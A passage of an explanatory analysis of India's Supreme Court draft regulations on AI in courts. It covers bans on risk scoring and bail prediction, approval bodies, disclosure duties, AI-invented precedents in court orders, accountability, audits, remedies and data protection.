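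Regulation 7 adds to the confusion by allowing opaque systems under "heightened scrutiny", with restrictions where liberty is at risk. SCAORA calls this a contradiction because it believes no modern generative system is truly explainable, and it wants a ban on such systems in all high-risk work. The Jodhpur university suggests a compromise. Tools that directly affect liberty or a judge's decision would have to be fully explainable. Translation and similar tools would need only documented training data, proof of reliability, and some after-the-fact explanation of the output. That seems more workable, because a person can check a translation against the original without knowing how the software produced it.

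### Three tools tested against the text

| Tool | Likely result | Main provisions | Could a Chief Justice waive the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-risk score | Forbidden | 20(1)(d) and (f) | No |
| Bail outcome predictor | Probably forbidden | 16(1), perhaps 20(1)(d) | Unclear |
| Release-date calculator | Probably outside the rules | Definition of AI in 3(1)(m) | No need, unless it counts as AI |

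#### A flight-risk score

The draft rules would plainly forbid a machine learning model that rates how likely an accused person is to flee, even if the model were accurate, public and purely advisory.

It is less clear whether the draft rules forbid a simple checklist like the American PSA. They forbid risk scoring by an "AI System", and a clerk adding up nine facts on paper isn't using one. Even a spreadsheet that did the addition wouldn't learn from data, although the checklist's developers used data about past cases to set the points. So a High Court might be able to introduce a paper risk score while the draft forbids a more accurate one that uses AI. If the committee objects to all risk scores, it could close this gap by defining them without mentioning AI.

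#### A predictor of bail outcomes

A tool like IBPS estimates what the judge will do, so its output is not a risk score as the draft defines the term. Clause (f) doesn't cover it either, because it doesn't list judges among the people whose conduct AI may not predict. Regulation 16's ban on predicting the outcome of disputes is the clearest obstacle. The draft doesn't define "dispute", but a contested bail application probably qualifies. Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations* also describes the draft as barring AI from predicting bail outcomes.

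Mishra and colleagues conclude that the draft rules do not expressly protect the ban on outcome prediction from being relaxed. Regulation 56 would let a Chief Justice relax any provision for a particular court or tool, except the prohibitions in regulation 20, and the ban is in regulation 16.

The risk is smaller than Mishra and colleagues suggest, because regulation 56 also forbids any relaxation that violates the general principles in Chapter II, which includes regulation 16. But a Chief Justice who wanted to test a bail predictor could argue that the ban is a detailed rule and not a general principle. Moving the ban to regulation 20, as they propose, would settle the question.

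The ban might also stop the most promising use of these models, which is to check past bail orders for inconsistency. Regulation 19 permits tools for assessing court performance, but a tool that checks bail orders would predict each outcome and compare the prediction with the order, and the draft makes no exception for cases that are already over. Mishra and colleagues would limit performance tools to institutions and forbid AI assessments of individual judges. A High Court could then look for unusual orders across a district, but not rank the judges who wrote them.

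Lawyers could probably keep using such a predictor in their own offices, because the draft governs the functions of courts, and a legal-aid lawyer's decision about which client to visit first is not a court function.

#### A calculator of release dates

A program that calculates when a prisoner qualifies for release under section 479 of the BNSS probably isn't AI under the draft, because it applies a rule and doesn't learn.

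If someone persuaded a court that the section 479 date calculation was AI, clause (d) could forbid it. The clause lists "evaluation of bail eligibility" among the forbidden forms of risk scoring, and that seems to describe working out whether a prisoner qualifies under section 479. The better reading is that the clause covers only risk scores, which estimate future behaviour, as a date calculation does not. But the clause also lists the credibility of witnesses, which isn't future behaviour, so a lawyer could argue that the drafters meant to go beyond their own definition.

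The doubt would matter more for a mixed system. Jail records are often out of date, so a court might use a language model to read the latest charge sheet and identify the exact sections of law. Ordinary software would then calculate the date. Because the calculation depends on AI, the whole system would fall under the regulations, and its use would depend on judges reading clause (d) narrowly. Adding a sentence that exempts software applying a statutory time limit would remove the risk.

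### Who would approve a tool?

Regulation 18 lets an "Appropriate Authority" decide where courts may use AI. For the Supreme Court, that authority is a new permanent Apex Body with at least 12 members. Six are judges: two from the Supreme Court, two High Court Chief Justices and two other High Court judges. The rest include a civil servant from the technology ministry, experts in finance and cybersecurity, and at least one advocate who knows technology law. The draft reserves no seat for a legal aid body or anyone who represents prisoners.

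Each High Court would have an AI Committee of at least three judges, supported by a secretariat under a district judge. The committee would approve tools for its own courts after an assessment of each tool's purpose, training data, security and risk of bias. Before approving a tool, it could order a trial in a test environment where the output could not affect any real case. The Jodhpur university wants such trials to be compulsory for high-risk tools.

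The draft rules don't clearly divide power between the two levels. The definitions leave approval of a tool to whichever body controls the courts that would use it, but regulation 24 also lets the Apex Body approve AI systems for "Court processes" in general. Kerala's courts might need only their own committee's approval for a transcription tool, or they might need the Apex Body's as well.

Mishra and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the Apex Body would approve and review tools that one of its own committees would "innovate, develop and deploy" to assist judges. They want to separate the people who build the tools from those who regulate them.

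A tool would get faster approval, within 30 days, if it is purely administrative, uses no personal data about the parties, and works much like a tool the authority has already approved. Approval means less when a developer keeps changing the model. The Jodhpur university notes that companies may update cloud-hosted models every week, and proposes that any material update cancel the approval and trigger a quick reassessment.

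### Is the draft too strict or too loose?

Most of the published criticism is that the draft is too loose. SCAORA wants no AI in work that directly affects litigants until better safeguards exist, and warns that overworked judges and staff may defer to AI. Mishra and colleagues likewise argue that the person who signs off on the output may do little more than legitimise it. The Jodhpur university wants the rules to also ban software that infers people's emotions or judges their credibility from their behaviour.

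Few respondents seem to have objected to the ban on risk scores. The Supreme Court Observer contrasts it with the European Union's AI Act, which classes many judicial uses of AI as high-risk and regulates them instead of forbidding them. India's approach is simpler to apply and avoids arguments about whether a score is fair. But it would also prevent Indian courts from running a trial like Dane County's to find out whether a score helps, even if Parliament and the public wanted to know. The Jodhpur university asks for one relaxation, a clear statement that courts may model delays and schedules.

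Lawyers object most strongly to Regulation 43, which would make them declare any use of AI in preparing a document for court. Choudhury reports in *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers* that SCAORA calls this "unjustified", since advocates already answer for everything they file, and fears that a declaration could prejudice the judge against the client. SCAORA would instead have lawyers certify that they have personally checked every citation.

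That alternative deals more directly with invented precedents, and the draft's rule on declaring AI use is vague. The Supreme Court Observer asks whether it covers the grammar suggestions in a word processor. It also worries that registry staff could object to a missing declaration in an urgent petition for someone's release, which lawyers may have only hours to prepare. The Surat accountants suggest requiring a declaration only when the use of AI was material. The forms for these declarations are supposed to be in two annexures, which the committee did not publish with the draft.

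The same regulation would require courts to tell the parties when AI materially assists with their case. Mishra and colleagues would go further and have judges disclose the AI's output and whether they followed it. They would not require judges to explain why they didn't follow it, because a judge who has to justify every disagreement may find it easier to agree.

### Can the Supreme Court impose these rules?

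The draft doesn't cite the legal power it relies on. Article 145 of the Constitution lets the Supreme Court make rules for its own procedure, with the President's approval. High Courts have separate powers over their own procedure and the courts below them. Both SCAORA and Mishra and colleagues therefore doubt that the Supreme Court can set binding standards for every court in the country. Mishra and colleagues recommend issuing binding rules for the Supreme Court alone and a model version for High Courts to adopt, as the Court's e-Committee did for live-streaming.

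Under Regulation 1, the rules would apply in a state only once the Chief Justice of its High Court issues a notification, and there is no deadline for doing so. A Chief Justice could also bring the permitted uses into force first and the prohibitions years later. The ban on risk scores might then protect an accused person in Delhi but not one in Patna. The Jodhpur university proposes giving every High Court a deadline of 24 months from the Supreme Court's own notification.

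Even if the draft regulations took effect, their "absolute" bans would be weaker than an Act of Parliament. Under regulation 54, any other law prevails if it conflicts with the regulations. Parliament could therefore authorise bail scores, subject to the Constitution.

In July 2026 Justice Narasimha told SCAORA that the committee would discuss the draft extensively in the coming weeks. No final version seems to have followed by early December, and no Chief Justice appears to have set a starting date for the rules. For now, courts follow their own High Court's policy, if it has one.

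### Police and prisons

The draft covers the use of AI by courts, but not by the police or jails. Suppose the police use software to rate an accused man as a high flight risk, and the prosecutor includes the rating in the papers opposing bail. The judge could apparently still read it, because the court itself hasn't used AI to score anyone. If the rating counts as evidence, clause (h) would require the prosecutor to disclose that AI produced it.

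This gap could matter a lot, because bail decisions in the Delhi theft cases that Surendranath and Andrew studied tended to match the investigating officer's view. The Jodhpur university wants the rules to cover AI material from prosecution agencies, including predictive risk reports.

The Supreme Court will not set wider rules for government AI soon. On 13 August 2026 it declined a request to regulate how the central and state governments use AI (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*). The advocate Narendra Kumar Goswami had asked for binding guidelines, bias audits and human oversight of high-risk systems. At the hearing, he pressed for an order requiring the government to disclose the high-risk AI it uses in policing, welfare and surveillance.

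The judges replied, "We are not the experts," and called the issue a highly technical matter of policy, according to The Pioneer's *Supreme Court asks Govt to consider AI ethics guidelines* (2026). They closed the case without giving an opinion on its merits and asked the authorities to consider Goswami's suggestions. One of the three judges, Joymalya Bagchi, also sits on the committee that wrote 57 detailed regulations on AI in courts. Closing the case is compatible with writing those regulations, since a court has more authority over its own procedure than over a ministry's software, but the police are left without equivalent rules.

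The Court is more willing to examine a particular use of AI. On the same day, the same three judges agreed to hear a challenge to the Delhi Police's alleged use of facial recognition on student protesters, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026). A. A. Rahim, a member of the Rajya Sabha, argues that no law authorises this surveillance and that it fails the constitutional test for intrusions on privacy. Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026) reports that the Court asked the central government and the Delhi police commissioner to respond. A ruling that the police need a specific law for such technology could also help someone challenge a police risk score in a bail case.

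## Who answers when a court's AI tool is wrong?

Indian judges, tribunals and officials have relied on precedents that AI tools invented, and in 2026 the Supreme Court threw out two of the resulting decisions. The Draft Regulations would make the judge or officer who used the tool solely accountable for the decision. They would also create registers, audits and incident reports. But someone harmed by an ordinary error, such as a bad translation, would mostly have to rely on existing remedies.

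### Four judgments that did not exist

The best-documented case began as a property dispute in Vijayawada, Andhra Pradesh. A lawyer had inspected the land for the trial court, and the defendants asked the judge to reject the lawyer's report. They alleged that the lawyer had colluded with the other side and had failed to bring a surveyor, which the High Court had required. On 19 August 2025 the judge refused their request, citing four judgments.

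The defendants' lawyer could not find any of the four cited cases, either by citation or by the parties' names. One citation, as both higher courts later reproduced it, gave the year as 1071. When the High Court asked for an explanation, the judge said she had used an AI tool for the first time and had believed its references. She had since searched law journals and official databases and found none of them, according to the Andhra Pradesh High Court's *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025* (2026).

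The High Court accepted her explanation and upheld her order in January 2026. Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari reasoned that an invented citation doesn't invalidate an order if the judge stated and applied the law correctly. In his view she had, because the inspection report was only one piece of evidence and the defendants could still challenge it at trial.

The Supreme Court took a harder line on 27 February. Justice Narasimha, who chairs the committee that wrote the Draft Regulations, and Justice Alok Aradhe declared that basing a decision on fake judgments is "a misconduct", not an error. Their order, *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (Supreme Court of India, 2026), temporarily barred the trial court from acting on the inspection report. They also asked for the views of the government's top lawyers and the Bar Council of India, which regulates advocates.

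In May the judges asked the Bar Council to set up an expert committee, as Shrivastava reported in *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (2026). Shrivastava wrote that a litigant had cited the fake judgments, but the High Court's order records that the judge got them from the AI tool herself. The Supreme Court does not seem to have given a final ruling in the case.

### Errors that survived an appeal

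In July the same two judges dealt with a worse case. The company law tribunal in Mumbai had opened insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another company's loans. The Supreme Court checked the six precedents the tribunal had relied on and found that three did not exist. The other three were real judgments, one cited under the wrong name, but the paragraphs the tribunal had attributed to them were invented.

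The bank that brought the case said its lawyers had not cited any of the six and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The appellate tribunal then listed all six in its judgment and dismissed the appeal. The invented paragraphs would have been harder to catch than the invented cases, because a search for the citation finds a real judgment, and someone then has to open it and look for the passage.

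In *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (Supreme Court of India, 2026), the judges ruled that a decision relying on fake precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the fakes affected the result. They set aside both tribunals' orders and told the first to decide the case again, preferably within two weeks.

The Supreme Court applied that rule to an official in September. A customs officer in Surat had imposed a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees on someone accused of declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown. Some cases cited in the order did not exist, and others did not support the points they were cited for, according to SCC Online's *Supreme Court sets aside ₹425.27-crore Customs penalty order* (2026). A different officer will now decide the matter.

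| Original decision | First review | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| Vijayawada trial court, August 2025 | High Court found the fakes but upheld the order, January 2026 | Suspended use of the inspection report, February 2026 |
| Company law tribunal, August 2024 | Appellate tribunal repeated the citations, September 2025 | Set aside both orders, July 2026 |
| Customs officer, October 2025 | High Court upheld the penalty, January 2026 | Set aside both orders, September 2026 |

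The first review left the decision standing in all three cases. These cases are not a representative sample, since errors that a High Court corrects may never reach the Supreme Court. But they show that a fake precedent can survive an appeal, even when the people affected can afford to keep litigating.

The Supreme Court's rule is simpler to apply than the High Court's, because nobody has to work out what influenced the judge. It also gives judges a strong reason to check their citations. But it penalizes whoever won, even if the decision was right and they had cited nothing false. If a judge grants bail for good reasons but adds one invented precedent, the July ruling, read literally, would make the bail order void. A higher court could keep the person out of jail by leaving the bail in place until the judge reconsiders, much as the Supreme Court ordered the parties in the company case to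 maintain the status quo.

### What happens to the people responsible?

None of these rulings penalised the person who wrote the original decision. The High Court accepted the Vijayawada judge's promise to be more careful, and the Supreme Court left any action against the customs officer to the officer's appointing authority. In the company case, the Supreme Court called a judge's reliance on fake precedents "a serious lapse" and used the word "misconduct" only for lawyers who cite them without checking. It ordered the Bar Council to write disciplinary norms for lawyers but gave no similar order about tribunal members.

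Lawyers and litigants have been caught too. In September 2025 a petitioner in the Delhi High Court withdrew a case after citing paragraphs 73 and 74 of a judgment that had only 27, according to NUSRL Ranchi's *From ChatGPT Citations to Constitutional Courts*. In January 2026 the Bombay High Court ordered a litigant to pay 50,000 rupees in costs over a submission with "give-away features" of AI, such as green tick boxes and repetition. The submission also named a case without giving a citation or a copy.

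The Supreme Court removed some of the High Court's remarks in the Bombay case "as a matter of indulgence", but called the citing of fake AI-generated judgments a "menace" in courts everywhere (LiveLaw's *Menace Of Citing AI-Generated Fake Judgments Rampant*). Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents* dates the order to 26 March 2026.

The problem continued in October, when the Supreme Court criticised an Advocate-on-Record who had submitted a compilation containing AI-generated fake judgments and then tried to blame the clients, according to Thyagarajan in *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments*. LiveLaw reported in *Supreme Court Flags AI-Generated Fake Judgments In Compilation Filed By Party* (2026) that the Court called it an "undesirable incident".

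The rules for lawyers are fairly clear. The Bar Council has told Parliament that advocates are responsible for everything they file, whether or not they used AI (Bar and Bench's *Can lawyers face action for AI-generated fake citations*). Regulation 43 of the Draft Regulations would also bar anyone who files false material from arguing in defence that AI generated it.

Checking is also fairly easy to automate. A simple program could look up every citation in a draft order and flag those missing from the official database. It would catch the four Vijayawada judgments. It would also have to search the text of each judgment to catch the invented paragraphs in the company case.

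### One mistranslation under the draft rules

Errors in other tools are harder to spot. Suppose a witness tells the police, in Odia, that he did not see the accused at the scene. A court's translation tool drops the "not", and a High Court judge who can't read Odia relies on the English version and refuses bail.

The Supreme Court of India's draft gives the courts a chance to find the problem before anyone uses the tool. Under regulation 35, the pre-approval assessment must cover the risks of error and hallucination and the procedure for remedying harm. A good assessment would measure how often the tool reverses the meaning of an Odia sentence. But the draft sets no maximum error rate and does not say who should write the assessment. It also gives the authorities six months after the rules take effect to produce a standard format, and they could approve tools in the meantime.

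Regulation 19 then requires someone to compare the translation with the original. But regulation 8 lets the officer skip this check for a recorded reason, without specifying which reasons are good enough, so "pressure of work" might do. This exception is also hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's July ruling, which came a month after the draft. Under that ruling, if a judge waived verification of an AI tool's legal research and one precedent turned out to be fake, the written reason would not save the order.

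Disclosure may be the best safeguard in this example. Regulation 43 requires the court to tell the parties about the AI translation, and the accused's lawyer may well be able to read the Odia and check the one sentence that matters. But while a court can make a lawyer reveal which AI system they used and how they verified its output, the lawyer has no equivalent right to question the court.

### Can a judge answer for a tool she can't check?

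Regulation 8 places accountability for an AI-assisted decision "exclusively" on the officer who made it, who in the Odia example is the judge. The officer could not excuse a decision that is "palpably incorrect, illegal, or harmful" by citing a hallucination or the opacity of the system.

There is a good argument for this rule. Only a judge can refuse bail, so if she could blame the software company or the translator, nobody with the authority to make the decision would have to defend it. Sole responsibility also protects her independence, because a registry or vendor that answered for her decisions would have a reason to interfere in them.

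But holding people responsible makes them more careful only if they can do something about the risk. The Vijayawada judge could have looked up four citations in a few minutes. A judge who uses speech-to-text to record testimony has heard the witness and can correct the transcript. The judge in the Odia example can't check the translation. American judges often overruled risk scores, but a score is much easier to doubt than a fluent translation from a language the judge doesn't know.

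A second reader won't always catch the error either. The Supreme Court of India describes a British law firm where a junior lawyer accepted a quotation from a statute that the firm's AI had made up, and the supervising partners missed it. When a court asked about the quotation, the firm sent a misleading explanation that its software had also helped produce.

The draft's own definitions suggest a fairer division of responsibility. It defines a Designated Officer as someone who verifies a tool's use and takes responsibility for it, and it describes the vendor as accountable for the tool's accuracy throughout its life. Both are hard to reconcile with the word "exclusively". The committee could instead make the judge answer for the decision and for anything she could reasonably have checked, the Designated Officer for the comparison with the original, and the authority that approved the tool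 for its known error rate. This would not need a new institution, because Regulation 8 already calls for "clear and documented lines of accountability".

Training might prevent more mistakes than assigning blame would. Regulation 49 requires regular training, including on hallucinations, for judges, advocates and staff who have to use AI. That training would have helped a judge using an AI tool for the first time.

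### Incident reports and the register

Suppose the accused's lawyer finds the missing "not" and tells the court. The error would count as an "AI Incident", which under the draft includes any wrong output that harms someone or creates a substantial risk of harm. Under regulation 39, the officer supervising the tool must report it immediately to the High Court's AI Secretariat. The secretariat enters it in a database, starts to fix the problem, and shares the lessons with other High Courts and the national Apex Body.

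Sharing error reports would be useful, since the same tool may be dropping the same word elsewhere. But the officer who has to report the error may also be the one who failed to catch it, and under regulation 8 a report could amount to a confession. Courts would probably hear about more errors if officers faced no penalty for honest mistakes they reported promptly.

The draft also doesn't require the secretariat to tell the accused about the error or to recheck other cases that the tool translated. If a clerk noticed the mistake a month after the hearing, the prisoner might never find out. This is probably the most serious gap in the incident rules, and adding one sentence to the draft could close it.

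The database would be internal. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, already runs a public monitor of AI incidents that includes the Vijayawada case (*Supreme Court Flags Use of AI-Generated Fake Judgments in Indian Trial Court*, 2026) and the company tribunal case (*Indian Supreme Court Overturns Rulings Based on Fake AI-Generated Legal Precedents*, 2026). An error that a registry corrects without publicity is unlikely to appear there.

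Each court would also keep an AI Register under regulation 37, listing its approved tools, their permitted purposes, their suppliers, and any assessments, audits and incidents. A defence lawyer could use it to check whether a tool had made similar mistakes before. However, the draft makes publication on the court's website "subject to data protection, confidentiality and cyber security" and doesn't specify who decides what to withhold. Regulation 45 is firmer, requiring every High Court to publish a yearly report on its AI systems, audit results and incidents, but a prisoner may need the information much sooner.

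### In-house audits

Regulation 38 requires a technical, legal and ethical audit of every tool at least once a year. The audits must be "in-house", and courts may not share source code, algorithms or datasets with any third party for an audit outside the court's premises. Yet regulation 12 calls for "independent oversight" of uses that put personal liberty at higher risk.

The AI Secretariat would have trouble providing that independence. It would audit vendors' systems, but it would also supervise trials of new tools, certify some tools as reliable, give others fast approval and keep the record of their failures. Finding a serious fault during an audit could therefore embarrass the Secretariat itself.

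The courts have two good reasons to be wary of outsiders. The first is security. Court files include the names of children and rape complainants, and an auditor who copied a dataset could leak them. Source code could also help an attacker. The second is judicial independence. A record of a judge's searches could reveal which way she was leaning before she had decided, and the government is a party to many of the cases and might want to know.

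Neither reason requires the secretariat to audit its own work. An outside expert could find the Odia error with a few hundred invented sentences and someone who reads both languages, without seeing source code or real case files. For deeper checks, staff from another High Court's secretariat could work on the premises, so no data would leave and no ministry would be involved. The ban on sharing material for audits "outside the Court premises" may allow this, but the words "in-house" make it doubtful.

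### What could the accused do about it?

Regulation 52 lets a party harmed by AI apply to the court that used it, which may make whatever order it thinks appropriate. But this special remedy covers only harm from the uses that regulation 20 prohibits, and translation is a permitted use. The accused could invoke the ban on unexplainable systems, but judges may be reluctant to read it so strictly that it ends AI translation in criminal cases.

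The Vijayawada defendants would probably have had no special remedy either. Legal research is a permitted use if the court has approved the tool, and the list of prohibited uses does not include using an unapproved chatbot. A judge who used a chatbot privately would also bypass the assessment, the register, the audits and any vendor contract.

The contracts would not help the accused much. Regulation 46 requires vendors to report incidents, cooperate with audits, accept liability if they break the agreement, and indemnify the court against harm caused by defects in their systems. The indemnity would reimburse the court, but a prisoner would get nothing unless someone first held the court liable. The contract must also divide liability between court and vendor when a litigant suffers harm, but the draft doesn't give the litigant a right to claim under it.

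Regulation 53 preserves every other legal remedy, and many lawyers would say that is enough. An appeal court can correct a mistranslation whatever caused it, and the Supreme Court threw out the fake precedents without needing any AI regulations. A new remedy for every AI error would also add applications to a system that already has too many, and losing parties could allege an AI error to get a second hearing.

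That argument is reasonable for most civil cases but weaker for bail. The accused has to learn of the error, find a lawyer and wait in jail, sometimes for months, for a High Court to decide. A narrower remedy could avoid most of the extra litigation. The accused would ask the same court to compare the AI output with its source. If the two differed on a point that mattered, the court would rehear the bail plea within days. The draft would let High Courts set procedures for AI grievances in general, so they might be able to create this remedy themselves.

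### What data protection law requires

An AI tool can also harm people by leaking their data. The general law on this is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, whose main duties start in May 2027 under the timetable the government notified in November 2025. Section 17 exempts courts and tribunals from most of those duties when they need personal data for judicial work. Courts do not have to get a person's consent or notify people of a leak, and nobody can use the Act to see, correct or erase what a court holds about them for that purpose. Courts must still take reasonable security measures, and they remain responsible for contractors who handle data for them.

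Some exemption makes sense. Otherwise an accused man might demand that a court erase a witness's statement about him, and the Data Protection Board, whose members the central government appoints, could supervise judges. But the exemption covers only processing necessary for the judicial function, and training a company's commercial model on old bail files would be hard to defend as necessary.

Regulation 47 requires court AI systems to comply with the Act, which adds little where the Act exempts the court. Regulation 48 would add more, requiring courts to get written authorisation before sending identifying details of parties or witnesses to a system they don't control. Courts would also have to prefer tools that use less personal data, especially where liberty is at stake, and anonymise data before training as far as technically feasible. Vendors would have to process sensitive data on the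 court's premises or on a "sovereign cloud", and could not retrain their models on court data without the AI Committee's written approval.

A judge who pasted a bail application into a public chatbot without permission would therefore break the rules. The secretariat would have to record the leak, but, as with the mistranslation, the draft doesn't require anyone to tell the applicant.
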